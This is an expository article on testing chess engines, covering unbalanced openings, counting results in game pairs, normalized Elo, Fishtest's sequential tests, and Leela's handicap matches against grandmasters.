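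To compare opening sets, Pohl ran matches between Stockfish 16 and Torch 1, another strong engine, with the same time control and one thread each. Only the openings changed, a comparison that published rating lists seldom allow. Each row of the table covers 1,000 games, and Pohl's sets are the six-move versions.

| Opening set | Stockfish wins | Draws | Torch wins | Stockfish's Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
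| Balanced, Stockfish project | 64 | 916 | 20 | 15 |
| Balanced, Feobos | 78 | 911 | 11 | 24 |
| Pohl, +0.85 to +0.94 | 335 | 569 | 96 | 85 |
| Pohl, +0.95 to +1.04 | 380 | 456 | 164 | 77 |
| Pohl, +1.05 to +1.14 | 425 | 356 | 219 | 73 |
| Unbalanced, Stockfish project | 375 | 470 | 155 | 78 |

Switching from balanced to unbalanced openings more than tripled Stockfish's measured lead. With 91% of games drawn in the balanced sets, no engine could have led by more than about 31 points. Stockfish 17.1 draws 49% of its games on Pohl's rating list, which is within the recommended range.

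Adding still more bias did not help. Stockfish won 90 more games with the harshest set in the table than with Pohl's mildest, but Torch won 123 more. The measured lead fell from 85 points to 73, but each figure has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the fall could be chance. In the eight-move sets, the lead also fell, from 82 points in the mildest band to 67 in the band from +1.05 to +1.14. It seems safe to conclude that the lead stops growing near a draw rate of 50% to 60%.

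These results also show why the ratio of wins to losses is misleading when the openings are biased. Stockfish won seven games for every one it lost from the Feobos openings, but only about two for every one it lost from Pohl's harshest set in the table, although it was no weaker a player. Each double win adds one win and one loss, which pulls the ratio towards one to one.

### Are the positions too lopsided?

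Stockfish's developers also test proposed changes from unbalanced openings. PavelChess, a contributor to their forum, objected in *UHO openings contain many too imbalanced positions* that many of these positions are too unbalanced to be useful. PavelChess ran a match between two copies of a recent Stockfish, one limited to searching 200,000 positions a move and the other to 100,000. They played 500 openings from the project's book, once from each side. The copy with the higher search limit won 416 games, lost 122 and drew 462.

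PavelChess concluded that about 25% of the openings were so lopsided that even twice the search effort could not save the weaker side. A good change to Stockfish typically adds between half a point and two points of Elo, much less than doubling the search does, so it could not save those positions either. Games from them would waste computing time and could distort the results. PavelChess proposed removing every opening that the stronger copy had lost.

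One developer replied that the team was already using an online database of analysed positions to monitor how sharp the openings were. The developer added that the team might later filter some out but saw no urgent need. Another suggested that PavelChess make a cleaned-up book and test it with the project's published procedure for comparing books.

The match supports the objection only in part. A single loss does not show that nobody can hold a position. If all 500 openings were equally difficult, and the stronger copy could hold each of them three times in four, the result would look much the same, and no opening would be hopeless. The match also separated the two copies very well, with the stronger one scoring 64.7%, a lead of about 105 points. If the side with the better position won every decisive game, then one copy or the other won at least 294 of the 500 pairs.

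PavelChess is right that some positions in a large, automatically selected file must lie well beyond the border, and that testers looking for a gain of one point can't waste many games. Replaying the 122 lost openings several times would show which of them the defender always loses. Removing them all after one game each would also throw out positions close to the border, which are the most useful. The second developer's answer therefore seems better, because a trial would show whether the smaller book detects real improvements in fewer games.

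### Is it the same skill as ordinary chess?

Choosing an opening is part of playing chess, and forced openings take that choice away. An engine that never enters a bad version of the King's Indian Defence doesn't need to be able to defend one. A critic could therefore object that TCEC tests engines on positions they would have avoided by choosing better openings.

TCEC's organisers accept that few engines would reach most of these positions on their own, and say this is deliberate. They see the ordinary starting position as one among thousands, and think a champion should play many kinds of position well. They make this point especially about neural-network engines, which in training focus on lines they rate highly and neglect those they rate lower.

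The positions are closer to normal chess than the criticism implies. Masters have played many of them, including every line in Pohl's collection, and some are currently popular. Games 11 and 12 of the season 20 final began from a line from a game that Anish Giri had won with White against Aryan Tari a few days earlier, at a leading tournament in the Netherlands. Leela played the same way as Giri, but Stockfish found a better defence than Tari had and drew.

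The move that decides a pair may also come long after the opening. In game 49 of the same final, Leela seemed to be heading for a draw when it moved its king into the corner on move 78, which allowed Stockfish to sacrifice a knight and break through. Sadler found that Leela chose this king move however long it searched. Stockfish then held the return game without much trouble. Leela's weakness in game 49 has little to do with the forced opening moves, and it could have shown the same weakness in any long defence.

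Testing from unbalanced openings may also favor engines that were developed with them. Stockfish's developers accept or reject changes according to results from unbalanced openings, so they have in effect trained Stockfish for the kind of contest that TCEC holds. An engine whose developers relied on balanced openings might do worse at TCEC than its general ability warrants. Nobody seems to have measured the size of this effect. It can't fully explain Stockfish's success, because Stockfish also led Torch from both balanced sets in Pohl's comparison, and the balanced and unbalanced rating lists rank the engines they share in the same order.

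Rankings from unequal starting positions carry over to ordinary play much better than the size of a lead does. Stockfish's 59–41 win in season 29 corresponds to 63 rating points, but only for games that begin near the border between a draw and a win. From the ordinary starting position, where top engines draw nearly all their games, the same difference in technique has almost no effect on the score. It would matter against an opponent that makes mistakes, because a mistake creates the kind of position that TCEC sets up in advance.

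Biased openings also can't separate engines indefinitely. As engines get closer to perfect play, they will hold more of the drawn positions and win more of the won ones, and both lead to tied pairs. Harsher openings would then only replace pairs of draws with pairs in which each engine wins once. The organisers foresaw a time when "something will have to give", though they were thinking of the rising draw rate. Season 28 still had 24 pairs with a winner, the most in any of the five finals whose pairs can be reconstructed, so biased openings can still separate the leading engines.

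## Counting results in pairs of games

Stockfish's developers look for improvements of one or two rating points, far smaller than any lead in a TCEC final and smaller than the random error of a match of several thousand games. Unbalanced openings help testers detect such small improvements, but testers get the full benefit only if they count the two games from each opening as one result.

### Why draws cost games

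Let d be the draw rate, and suppose the stronger engine wins a share r of the games that have a winner. Its average score is then

s = ½ + (1 − d) × (r − ½).

The last term is its lead per game. The random spread of a single result (its standard deviation) is about ½√(1 − d), because a win or a loss lands half a point from the middle and a draw lands on it. After n games, the random error of the average, called the standard error, is this spread divided by √n. For the lead to equal z standard errors, the match needs

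n = z² / (4 × (1 − d) × (r − ½)²) games.

If r stays the same, n therefore grows in proportion to 1/(1 − d). The next table shows this for an engine that wins 60% of the decisive games, with z = 2, a common threshold for taking a lead seriously.

| Draw rate | Average score | Elo lead | Games needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 70 | 100 |
| 50% | 55% | 35 | 200 |
| 90% | 51% | 7 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 50.5% | 3.5 | 2,000 |
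| 99% | 50.1% | 0.7 | 10,000 |

Every row contains 100 decisive games, and the draws only add playing time. A tester who wants a better than even chance of reaching the threshold needs more games in each row.

Draws make a lead harder to detect because they shrink the lead faster than they shrink the spread of results. They do not add noise. An engine that scored 51% without any draws would need about 10,000 games to show its lead, ten times as many as the engine in the third row.

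The calculation assumes that r does not change, but biased openings pull it towards one half by producing pairs in which each player wins one game. Anyone who counts the games separately will mistake these split pairs for random noise.

### Two games, five outcomes

Suppose two equal engines play from openings in which the better side wins with probability p and otherwise draws. If games are counted singly, each engine wins a fraction p/2 of them, loses p/2 and draws the rest, which gives a variance (the square of the spread) of p/4 per game. In a pair, each engine has the better side exactly once, so the only uncertainty left is whether the better side wins each game, which has a variance of p(1 − p)/4 per game. Pairing therefore reduces the variance by a fraction p, which is 10% for mild openings with p = 0.1 and 50% for openings with p = 0.5.

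A pair can give an engine 0, ½, 1, 1½ or 2 points. Chess programmers call a model with these five outcomes pentanomial, and the older model with win, draw and loss trinomial. In the forum thread *Do you test engines with or without using a book?* (Ozymandias and Michel, 2021), Michel Van den Bergh, a mathematician who posts as Michel, gives the variance per game for engines of nearly equal strength:

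- counted singly: (1 − d)/4
- counted in pairs: (1 − d)/4 − b²

Here b is the typical bias of the openings, meaning how far the better side's average score lies from one half.

The programmer H. G. Muller objected in the same thread that opening bias should hardly matter, estimating that even openings that varied by half a pawn would raise the number of games needed by only about 6%. That estimate used the wide spread of results in games with few draws. When most games are draws, the spread is much smaller, so the same bias makes up more of it. Still, Stockfish's developers were then using a nearly balanced book with a typical bias of 0.043 points and a draw rate of 80%, so pairing reduced the number of games needed by only 0.043²/0.05, or about 4%.

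Two years earlier, Michel and Laskos (2019), in *Fixed nodes games and the pentanomial model*, had measured a saving of about 15% with a less balanced book. Van den Bergh was unsure whether the cause was the openings or a tendency of two closely related engines to play alike from the same position. In the second case, the formula above would not hold. He grouped the games of about 150 Stockfish tests by opening, which gave 40,457 openings with about 106 results each. The bias varied across openings with a standard deviation of 72 Elo points, close to the 73 predicted by the formula from the correlation within pairs, so opening bias was enough to explain the correlation.

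Laskos and Michel also discuss the extreme case of two identical copies of Stockfish that search a fixed number of positions per move. The copies play the same game twice, so every pair is tied. If the games are counted singly, the match seems to have the usual amount of random noise, but it has none.

### One test of 20,000 games

Next Chess Move, a site that tracks Stockfish's progress, plays each development build 20,000 times against Stockfish 15, released in 2022. The build of 2 September 2025 played with 30 seconds a game plus 0.3 seconds a move. The games started from unbalanced openings, and the build played each opening from both sides. It won 8,183 games, lost 2,260 and drew 9,557. The 10,000 pairs ended as follows.

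| Points for the newer build | Pairs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| ½ | 307 |
| 1 | 3,534 |
| 1½ | 6,068 |
| 2 | 86 |

Counted by game, the newer build scored (8,183 + 9,557/2)/20,000 = 0.6481. Elo's formula turns this into a lead of

400 × log₁₀(0.6481/0.3519) ≈ 106 points.

Counted by pair, it won 6,154, lost 312 and tied 3,534. That is a score of (6,154 + 3,534/2)/10,000 = 0.7921, and a lead of

400 × log₁₀(0.7921/0.2079) ≈ 232 points.

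To find the random error, start with single games. The variance is the average squared result minus the square of the average:

0.4092 + 0.4779/4 − 0.6481² ≈ 0.1086.

A pair's score is its average score per game, which can be 0, ¼, ½, ¾ or 1. The same calculation with the counts in the table gives a variance of 0.0202. Because a pair uses two games, this has to be doubled to 0.0404 to compare it with the single-game variance of 0.1086. Pairing therefore cuts the variance to 37% of the single-game figure, and a tester who ignored the pairing would need 2.7 times as many games for the same precision.

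The difference between the two variances also gives an estimate of the book's bias, b. Here b² is about 0.068, so b is about 0.26 and the better side scored roughly 76%. The books of 2021 were far less biased.

Normalized Elo combines the lead and the noise in one number:

(800/ln 10) × (score − ½) / (spread per game).

The spread per game is √0.0404 ≈ 0.201, so the result is 347.4 × 0.1481/0.201 ≈ 256. With the single-game spread it would be 156. The factor 347.4, which is 800/ln 10, makes the normalized lead agree with the ordinary Elo lead for a small lead in balanced games without draws, where the spread is one half. In Uski's match of 4,902 games between a development version and Stockfish 17, the pair counts were 0, 183, 1,495, 770 and 3. The testing software reported an ordinary lead of 42.2 and a normalized lead of 102.7, and the formula gives the same normalized lead.

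### Why one result has three numbers

The 106-point Elo lead describes the newer build's average score per game under the test conditions, while the 232-point lead describes how often it wins a pair. An engine that wins a pair 1½–½ gets 75% of the points but full credit for the pair, so counting by pair roughly doubles any lead in score. Converting to Elo then increases large leads a little further.

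The larger figure provides hardly any more evidence. The newer build's score was 104 standard errors above one half when counted by game, with the error estimated from the pairs, and 106 when counted by pair. Treating the games as independent would have given 64, so nearly all of the gain comes from estimating the error correctly rather than from counting by pair. The ±2.12 margin that Next Chess Move prints beside the 106 Elo lead already accounts for the pairs. Treating the games as independent would give about ±3.5.

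For the January 2026 list, Pohl recalculated all ratings by pair and found that the gaps were 2 to 2.5 times wider, while the margins of error grew only from ±4 to ±5.5. He concluded that the pair list was much more reliable. But the ±4 margin treats the games as independent. For Integral, an engine in the middle of the list, the pair counts imply a margin of about ±3 on the ordinary scale, so the two lists are about equally precise when both margins are calculated from pairs.

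Some testers report the ratio of pairs won to pairs lost instead of rating points. The ratio was almost 20 to one for the September 2025 build, 4.2 to one in Uski's match, and up to 4.5 to one for Stockfish 17 against version 16, according to Stockfish's release announcement. The ratio leaves out the tied pairs, so it does not show how many games the result took.

A lead of N normalized Elo points takes about 483,000/N² games to reach two standard errors.

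| Normalized lead | Games for two standard errors |
|---|---|
| 256 | 7 |
| 100 | 48 |
| 10 | 4,800 |
| 2 | 121,000 |
| 1 | 483,000 |

A match of 7 games is too short for the formula to be accurate, but the lower rows are realistic. *Useful data*, a page of Stockfish's documentation, reports 50,000 games between Stockfish with and without tablebases. The version without them trailed by 1.26 ± 1.46 Elo points, or 2.64 on the normalized scale. If that is the true gap, a match of about 70,000 games would have only an even chance of showing a lead of at least two standard errors.

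Normalized Elo is also better than ordinary Elo for comparing opening books. In *Opening testing suites efficiency*, Laskos tested two books by having Stockfish play 2,000 games with each against a copy of itself that had half the time. The first book gave the larger Elo lead, 122 versus 119. The second produced more draws and so less noise, which made its normalized lead larger, about 203 versus 194. Both differences were within the margin of error, but the example shows how the two measures can rank books in opposite orders.

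### How much unbalanced openings save

A few years before unbalanced books became standard, Laskos, in *Ways to avoid "Draw Death" in Computer Chess*, tried to measure the saving. He started the games from early endgame positions, which imitate the high draw rates of slow games but finish quickly. A development version of Stockfish played version 8 from balanced positions, from balanced positions with White having four times as much time, and from unbalanced ones. Each match had 3,000 games. Converted to the scale used above, and with errors from the pairs except where noted, the results were:

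| Starting positions | Draw rate | Normalized lead |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced, counted singly | 95.8% | 13 ± 13 |
| Balanced | 95.8% | 16 ± 13 |
| Balanced, extra time for White | 94.3% | 21 ± 13 |
| Unbalanced | 54.4% | 34 ± 13 |

Laskos compared the first row with the last and concluded that unbalanced openings with pair counting need about seven times fewer games. In a similar experiment against Stockfish 7, with 1,000 games per match, he estimated about 50 times fewer. Both estimates are very uncertain because the lead was barely detectable in the balanced matches. In the second experiment, the balanced match ended with 8 wins, 4 losses and 988 draws, which is consistent with no lead. The method clearly needs fewer games, though, since the newer version finished eight standard errors ahead in that experiment's unbalanced match.

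### Fishtest and stopping early

Stockfish's developers use a system called Fishtest to test proposed changes. Volunteers install a program that plays test games on their computers, as Stockfish's *get involved* page explains. By 2023 the system could run tests on tens of thousands of processor cores, according to Stockfish's notes on version 16. In the standard procedure, described in Stockfish's *Creating my first test*, the changed version plays the current one at 10 seconds a game plus 0.1 seconds a move. If it passes, it plays again at 60 seconds a game plus 0.6 seconds a move. A change that passes both tests goes to the maintainers for review.

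Fishtest does not fix the number of games in advance. Stopping a match as soon as the new version was clearly ahead would let through many worthless changes, because even two equal engines drift apart in score by chance at some point in a long match. A sequential probability ratio test allows early stopping while limiting this error. It compares two hypotheses about the size of the lead, such as 0 and 2 points, by tracking the log-likelihood ratio (LLR), which measures how much better the larger lead explains the results so far. If developers accept a 5% chance of wrongly passing a change and a 5% chance of wrongly failing one, the test passes when the LLR reaches +2.94 and fails when it reaches −2.94.

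Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest* explains that the LLR behaves like a random walk. Write t for the observed lead divided by the spread per game, and t₀ and t₁ for the values that the two hypotheses predict. After n games,

LLR ≈ n × (t₁ − t₀) × (t − (t₀ + t₁)/2).

The total rises when the observed lead is nearer to t₁ and falls when it is nearer to t₀. *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, a programmer's guide, gives an example with the hypotheses 0 and 5, which correspond to t₀ = 0 and t₁ = 5/347.4 = 0.0144. After 4,186 games, the pair counts were 130, 455, 782, 570 and 156, so t is 0.0556. The formula gives 4,186 × 0.0144 × (0.0556 − 0.0072) ≈ 2.9, and the guide reports 2.90. The test had a slightly more lenient upper limit of 2.89, so it stopped and passed the change.

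The exact calculation needs the probabilities of all five pair outcomes, which nobody knows beforehand. Fishtest therefore uses a generalized version of the test that estimates them from the results, once under each hypothesis.

Chessprogramming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* lists Stockfish's hypotheses as 0 and 2 normalized points for short games and 0.5 and 2.5 for long ones. For changes that only simplify the program, the hypotheses are −1.75 and 0.25, so that a harmless simplification usually passes. In a match like Uski's, 2 normalized points equal about 0.8 ordinary ones.

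The random-walk approximation also gives the average length of a test. The next table lists these averages for the hypotheses 0 and 2 with 5% error rates.

| True normalized lead | Chance of passing | Average number of games |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | below 0.1% | 59,000 |
| 0 | 5% | 160,000 |
| 1 | 50% | 262,000 |
| 2 | 95% | 160,000 |
| 4 | above 99.9% | 59,000 |

A fixed-length match with the same error rates would need about 327,000 games, so early stopping saves about half of those games when either hypothesis is true, and more when the change is clearly good or bad. A single test can run much longer than average, especially if the true value lies between the hypotheses, but *Introduction to SPRTs* notes that the test is certain to end eventually. The Stockfish project estimates that a short game takes about half a minute on one core, so 160,000 games would take about 1,300 core-hours. Stockfish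 developers are told never to stop a standard test by hand, except to correct a critical bug very early.

The hypotheses are in normalized Elo so that test length depends only on the chosen hypotheses, not on the draw rate or the opening book. The Stockfish maintainer vondele (2024) proposed another unit, arguing that it should be based on game pairs from the start. Van den Bergh replied that normalized Elo already was, because Fishtest computes it from the five pair counts. A better book still helps, because it gives a good change a larger lead in normalized Elo and so a better chance of passing.

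According to Stockfish's *Fishtest faq*, the total playing time a test needs is proportional to the length of a game divided by the square of the normalized Elo. To compare opening books, the FAQ recommends playing the current version against itself with about 30% more time for one side, for some 60,000 games per book, and checking which book gives the larger normalized Elo lead. Such tests showed that unbalanced books are better than balanced ones. The FAQ warns against using an older version as the opponent, because developers kept the changes that did well with the book they were using, so the match would favour that book.

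Early stopping makes the measured gain of a successful change too large on average, because a change that is lucky in its early games is more likely to pass, and its estimate includes the luck. According to the Stockfish project, the estimates are unbiased only if they include the changes that failed, and the gain in a later match of fixed length will usually be smaller than the sum of the individual gains. This effect would appear even if the opponents and openings stayed the same, so it is separate from the loss of Elo when they change.

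Fishtest also relies on results from thousands of computers that it does not control. It assumes that the five outcomes have the same probabilities on each computer, and uses a chi-squared test to find machines whose results differ too much from the average.

### Picking the best of ten

Lucky winners become a bigger problem when testers compare many alternatives at once. The October 2026 study *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* measured this effect. Its main experiment had 17,400 games between copies of a weakened Stockfish, with ten forced first moves for White and ten forced replies to White's most common first move, advancing the king's pawn two squares. Each of the 20 openings had 290 games at each of three strength settings.

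The most successful opening changed from one setting to the next, and in two settings it led by only one game. There was no reliable statistical evidence that the best opening depends on the strength of the players (p = 0.31 for White's moves and 0.84 for Black's replies). With 290 games, the standard error of a win rate is about three percentage points, which is as large as the differences between openings that the researchers considered plausible. If all ten openings were equally good, the highest and lowest win rates would still typically differ by about nine points.

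In simulations where the openings' true win rates had a standard deviation of three points, the opening with the best record was actually the best only 44% of the time. Raising this to 80% took about 5,000 games per opening, or about 10,000 if the standard deviation was two points. Even with 20,000 games per opening, the wrong opening had the best record in 7% to 15% of simulations. Shortlists were more reliable. With 290 games, the best opening was among the top three 78% of the time.

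One of the study's results also shrank in a retest. White won 40.0% of games in the main experiment after advancing the queen's pawn one square, against 46.9% after the other nine moves. The difference stayed significant after a correction for having picked the worst of ten moves. The researchers then fixed the hypothesis and played 2,700 new games, in which the gap shrank to 37.4% against 40.0%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The new test had only about a 70% chance of confirming an effect of the original size, so the move may still be weaker than the others.

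To check that the method could find a large effect, the researchers ran it on Connect Four, where the first player can force a win only by starting in the centre column. Centre openings won 63.1% of 290 games, openings in the other columns won 40.6% on average, and the tests easily detected the difference.

The engines in this study played at 10 milliseconds a move with deliberate random errors, so its sample sizes do not directly apply to matches between full-strength engines. Pairing games would not have helped the study, because exchanging sides cancels the effect of the opening, which the researchers wanted to measure.

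### Tied pairs

A tied pair does not show which engine is stronger, but it suggests that the gap is not very large, so it affects the estimated lead. The published counts are enough to work out how many tied pairs were double draws and how many were double wins. A pair that ends 1½–½ contains exactly one draw, so any other drawn games must belong to double draws. In the September 2025 test, that leaves 9,557 − 307 − 6,068 = 3,182 drawn games, or 1,591 double draws. The other 1,943 tied pairs were double wins, which account for most of the newer build's 2,260 losses.

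| Test | Pairs | Double draws | Double wins | All tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next Chess Move, against Stockfish 15 | 10,000 | 15.9% | 19.4% | 35.3% |
| Pohl's list, 16 engines | 60,000 | 19.5% | 19.4% | 38.9% |
| Stockfish, with and without tablebases | 25,000 | 24.2% | 33.2% | 57.4% |
| Uski, against Stockfish 17 | 2,451 | 27.2% | 33.8% | 61.0% |

Engines that are closer in strength tie more of their pairs. Even with the best openings, two equal engines tie half of their pairs. In the last two tests, more than half of the pairs were tied, probably because some of the openings are much too mild and others much too harsh.

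The right level of opening bias also depends on the time allowed per game. In *VLTC Stockfish testing*, Pohl (2026) plays Stockfish versions against each other with 30 minutes a game plus five seconds a move. By November, 63% of the 27,000 games had ended in draws despite unbalanced openings. Each match of 3,000 games takes five days and has a stated error margin of about eight points. One development build led Stockfish 19 by nine points, just outside that margin.

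Openings that are too mild or too harsh require more games, by an amount that follows from the variance formula. Let p be the probability that the better side wins, and suppose an improvement multiplies the odds of that win by a small fixed factor. The lead per game and the variance in pairs are then both proportional to p(1 − p). The number of games needed is proportional to the variance divided by the square of the lead, so it grows as 1/(p(1 − p)). Openings that the better side wins 10% or 90% of the time need 2.8 times as many games as openings at 50%, and those at 1% or 99% need 25 times as many.

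## Handicap matches

In a handicap match, the stronger player has the disadvantage in every game, unlike in a game pair, where each engine has the better side once. The stronger player may start without a knight, let its opponent place extra stones on a Go board, or have less time to think. Chess players call such a handicap "odds", so an engine that starts without a knight gives knight odds.

Testers can measure skill with a handicap in two ways. They can increase the handicap between two players until the score is even, and its size then measures the gap between them. They can also keep the handicap fixed and look for opponents who score 50% against the player giving it. Those opponents' rating is the handicap's break-even rating.

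The score doesn't have to be exactly even. If the stronger side scores a share s against opponents with an average rating of R, Elo's formula gives an estimated break-even rating of

R + 400 × log₁₀(s/(1 − s)).

If an engine starts without a knight and scores 60% against players rated 2400, then by the Elo formula it should score 50% at the same handicap against players rated about 2470, which is its break-even rating. This estimate is most reliable when the measured score is near 50%, because the formula then adds only a small correction to the opponents' rating.

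Handicaps are most useful when the players are as far apart as engines and humans, because they provide games that both sides can win.

Removing one of the engine's knights almost certainly turns the starting position from a draw into a loss. A perfect opponent would then win every game, and the engine scores only when its opponent makes a mistake that gives the win away. Material handicaps therefore mainly measure how well the engine exploits its opponent's mistakes.

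### How Leela learned to play a piece down

Ordinary engines are poor at handicap chess. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) reports that before 2023 even the top engines could not consistently beat players rated above 2000 when the engines started with a serious handicap. An engine that assumes strong replies generally doesn't favor moves that set problems only a weaker player would get wrong.

The first of the Leela project's three changes was a setting called Contempt, which makes Leela treat its opponent as a weaker player. In the forum thread *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster and Komodo developer, credits the idea to a member of the Leela team known as Naphthalin. Sadler found that the setting worked very well in odds games, where playing the best moves matters much less than creating and keeping tension. Leela often has to make its position even worse,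 for example by giving up two more pawns, to have any chance of winning.

The second change was a specialised neural network. Marcogio9 (2024) explains in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* that the developers had the Contempt version play knight-odds games against an engine that imitates strong human players, then retrained the network on those games. The network could then learn which lopsided positions human-like players tend to misplay, and which openings lead to them.

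The third change was to the search. Leela examines a position by following one line of moves after another, spending more and more visits on the moves that turn out best for the side to move. It does this for both sides, so the longer it searches, the closer the opponent's simulated play gets to perfect. Joshi's method, search-contempt, keeps the ordinary search for Leela's own moves. At each position where the opponent is to move, it uses the ordinary search for only a fixed number of visits, then freezes the share of visits each reply has received and picks later replies at random in those proportions.

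Suppose the limit is ten visits, and three replies have received six, three and one. From then on, Leela explores them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, even if further search shows that the third wins for the opponent. Leela can therefore search deeply for its own best moves while still modelling an opponent who often overlooks the right reply.

Joshi tested both searches at queen odds against a fixed opponent.

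| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4% | 36.8% |
| 800 | 35.3% | 57.8% |
| 20,000 | 25.4% | 81.7% |

With the ordinary search, Leela did worse at 20,000 positions a move than at 800, because its play came to resemble that of a normal top engine. The developers had therefore limited the search to about 800 positions at queen odds, 10,000 at rook odds and 20,000 at knight odds. With search-contempt, Leela kept improving as it searched more. Joshi reports that search-contempt added about 150 points to the Leela programs' online ratings against humans.

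### Matches against strong players

The next table lists the main matches. The score is in points, with Leela's first.

| Date | Opponent | Leela starts without | Clock for the human | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | a knight | mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 3–7 |
| 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | a knight | 15 minutes + 10 seconds | 15–3 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | a knight | mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 9.5–4.5 |
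| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | a knight | 60 minutes + 30 seconds | 3.5–4.5 |
| Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | a rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 9.5–4.5 |
| November 2025 | 17 players in Jerusalem | a rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds | 22–9 |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | a queen (Xiong without a knight) | 3 minutes + 1 second | 14–20 |

The matches against Navara and Liang show how much the specialised network added. The two grandmasters had almost the same rating (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin*, 2025). In games of three minutes plus two seconds a move, Navara scored 4.5 out of 6 against the ordinary network with Contempt, and Liang scored 2 out of 10 against the specialised one. By Elo's formula, the two results are more than 400 points apart. With so few games, the true difference could be much smaller, but it is unlikely to be zero.

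Liang's match also showed the effect of the clock. Kaufman announced in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* that play would start at ten minutes plus five seconds, and that Liang could ask for a different clock after every two games. Liang won one and drew three of the four slower games. All six of Leela's wins came at the fastest speed.

The score of 14 wins, two draws and two losses against Lenderman was the most surprising result, because the games were much longer. The best earlier result at that speed was Komodo Dragon's three wins, eight draws and ten losses across three matches against grandmasters. Lenderman was rated about 2500, which would make the break-even rating about 2780. But the match was unofficial, and Lenderman seems to have rushed the later games.

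Benjamin, a former US champion who had advised IBM's Deep Blue team in 1997, played eight games against Leela at classical speed. He was rated 2473, down from a peak of 2620. Leela took about a second a move and alternated between starting without its queenside knight and without its kingside knight. Benjamin won the first two games and drew the third. The developers then raised Leela's search limit from 20,000 to 30,000 positions a move, and it won one of the remaining five games and drew four. In the thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass et al., 2025), Kaufman said that the improvement could be a coincidence. Benjamin's 4.5–3.5 win implies that a player rated about 2430 would break even against Leela at these odds, but with only eight games the uncertainty is roughly plus or minus 160 points.

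The Jerusalem event is the largest of the classical tests. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports 38 games against 19 players on 29 November 2025, 31 of them at rook odds. The players sat together in a chess club, which made cheating difficult, and received prize money for wins and draws. Leela ran on Kaufman's home computers and played up to a dozen games at once at blitz speed.

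At rook odds, Leela won 18 games, drew eight and lost five. Its opponents' average rating was 2166, so its 71% score puts the break-even rating at 2321. Against the titled players alone, Leela won nine, drew five and lost three, which gives 2417. Kaufman says a higher figure against stronger players is normal for the Leela programs. They choose moves as if the opponent were strong enough to break even, so when the opening goes well for the human, they often allow an early draw by repetition, which weaker players accept while stronger ones play on.

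That explanation doesn't fit these games well. Leela drew 29% of its games with the titled players and 21% with the others. By the formula, the two groups differ by about 270 rating points, yet Leela's score fell only from 75% against the others to 68% against the titled players. The groups had just 14 and 17 games, so chance could account for the pattern. Inaccurate ratings could too, since most of the players were between 12 and 23, and young players are often stronger than their ratings.

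In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could beat Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games, with Leela missing a queen and the human missing a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) gives the results. Several international masters and a grandmaster tried at three minutes without extra time, and Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games. Kaufman then allowed an extra second a move. After several more days and over 400 more games, Xiong, whose official blitz rating is above 2700, won the prize with a total of 20–14 despite a losing first day. The next best player, Felix Xie, scored 25–32.

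Kaufman calculated Leela's performance rating in the slower of these games on four scales. It was 2614 by the opponents' FIDE classical ratings, 2582 by their FIDE blitz ratings, 2860 on Lichess and 3036 on Chess.com. All four numbers come from the same games, so a break-even rating should be reported with its scale. Leela took between one and two seconds a move, and in the games with faster clocks its performance rating was more than 100 points higher on every scale.

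### Kaufman's break-even ratings

Kaufman has published estimates for the main handicaps at blitz and classical speeds. The blitz estimates date from March 2025, shortly after the developers introduced search-contempt, and use Lichess ratings. The classical estimates date from December 2025 and use FIDE ratings.

| Leela starts without | Blitz, 5 minutes + 3 seconds (Lichess) | Classical, 90 minutes + 30 seconds (FIDE) |
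|---|---|---|
| Queen | 2550 | – |
| Rook | 3050 | about 2400 |
| Knight | 3200 | about 2600 |

Carlsen's Lichess blitz rating was 3131 when Kaufman made the first set of estimates, so Kaufman thought even Carlsen would lose a blitz match with an extra knight. At queen odds, Kaufman expected a typical international master, with a FIDE rating of 2400, to win and a typical FIDE master, with 2300, to lose. For the classical figures, Kaufman added about 100 points if the players have only 45 minutes, and another 100 if the pieces on the back row start shuffled.

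The figure of 2600 for knight odds in classical chess is plausible, but the matches above include only ten such games, eight against Benjamin and two in Jerusalem. Leela won both in Jerusalem, one of them against the highest-rated player in the event. An indirect estimate is similar. Benjamin's match put the break-even rating at about 2430 before the developers introduced search-contempt, and adding Joshi's 150 points gives 2580. But those 150 points came from online games, most of them probably fast, so the gain in classical chess may be different.

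The gap between rook and knight odds has somewhat better support. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports that Nakamura lost a blitz match to Leela 14–2 at knight odds and then another 9.5–4.5 at rook odds. By the Elo formula, Leela performed about 210 points worse at rook odds, although it had faster hardware in that match. Kaufman estimates the gap at 150 points in blitz and 200 in classical chess.

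The time control is the largest source of uncertainty. Between February and December 2025, Leela scored 39 wins, 11 draws and nine losses at rook odds against identified grandmasters in the world's top 50, mostly in games of three minutes plus two seconds a move. Its opponents' average rating was 2714, so its performance rating was 2909, compared with 2321 in Jerusalem. Kaufman concludes that a handicap widens the gap between blitz and classical chess, to about 600 points at rook odds from the 500 that people usually assume. But he suspects that the young players in Jerusalem were underrated to some degree, and if they were underrated by 100 points, the extra 100 would disappear.

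### Stones in Go

In Go, a weaker player may put two or more stones on the board before the game begins. Players have long used the number of stones to describe a gap in skill, and some have used it to guess how far they were from perfect play. In *Code Name* (2026), a Go forum thread, one contributor recalled the twentieth-century master Go Seigen saying that against a god, the result would be uncertain with two stones, he would be fairly sure of winning with three, and he would bet his life on the game with four.

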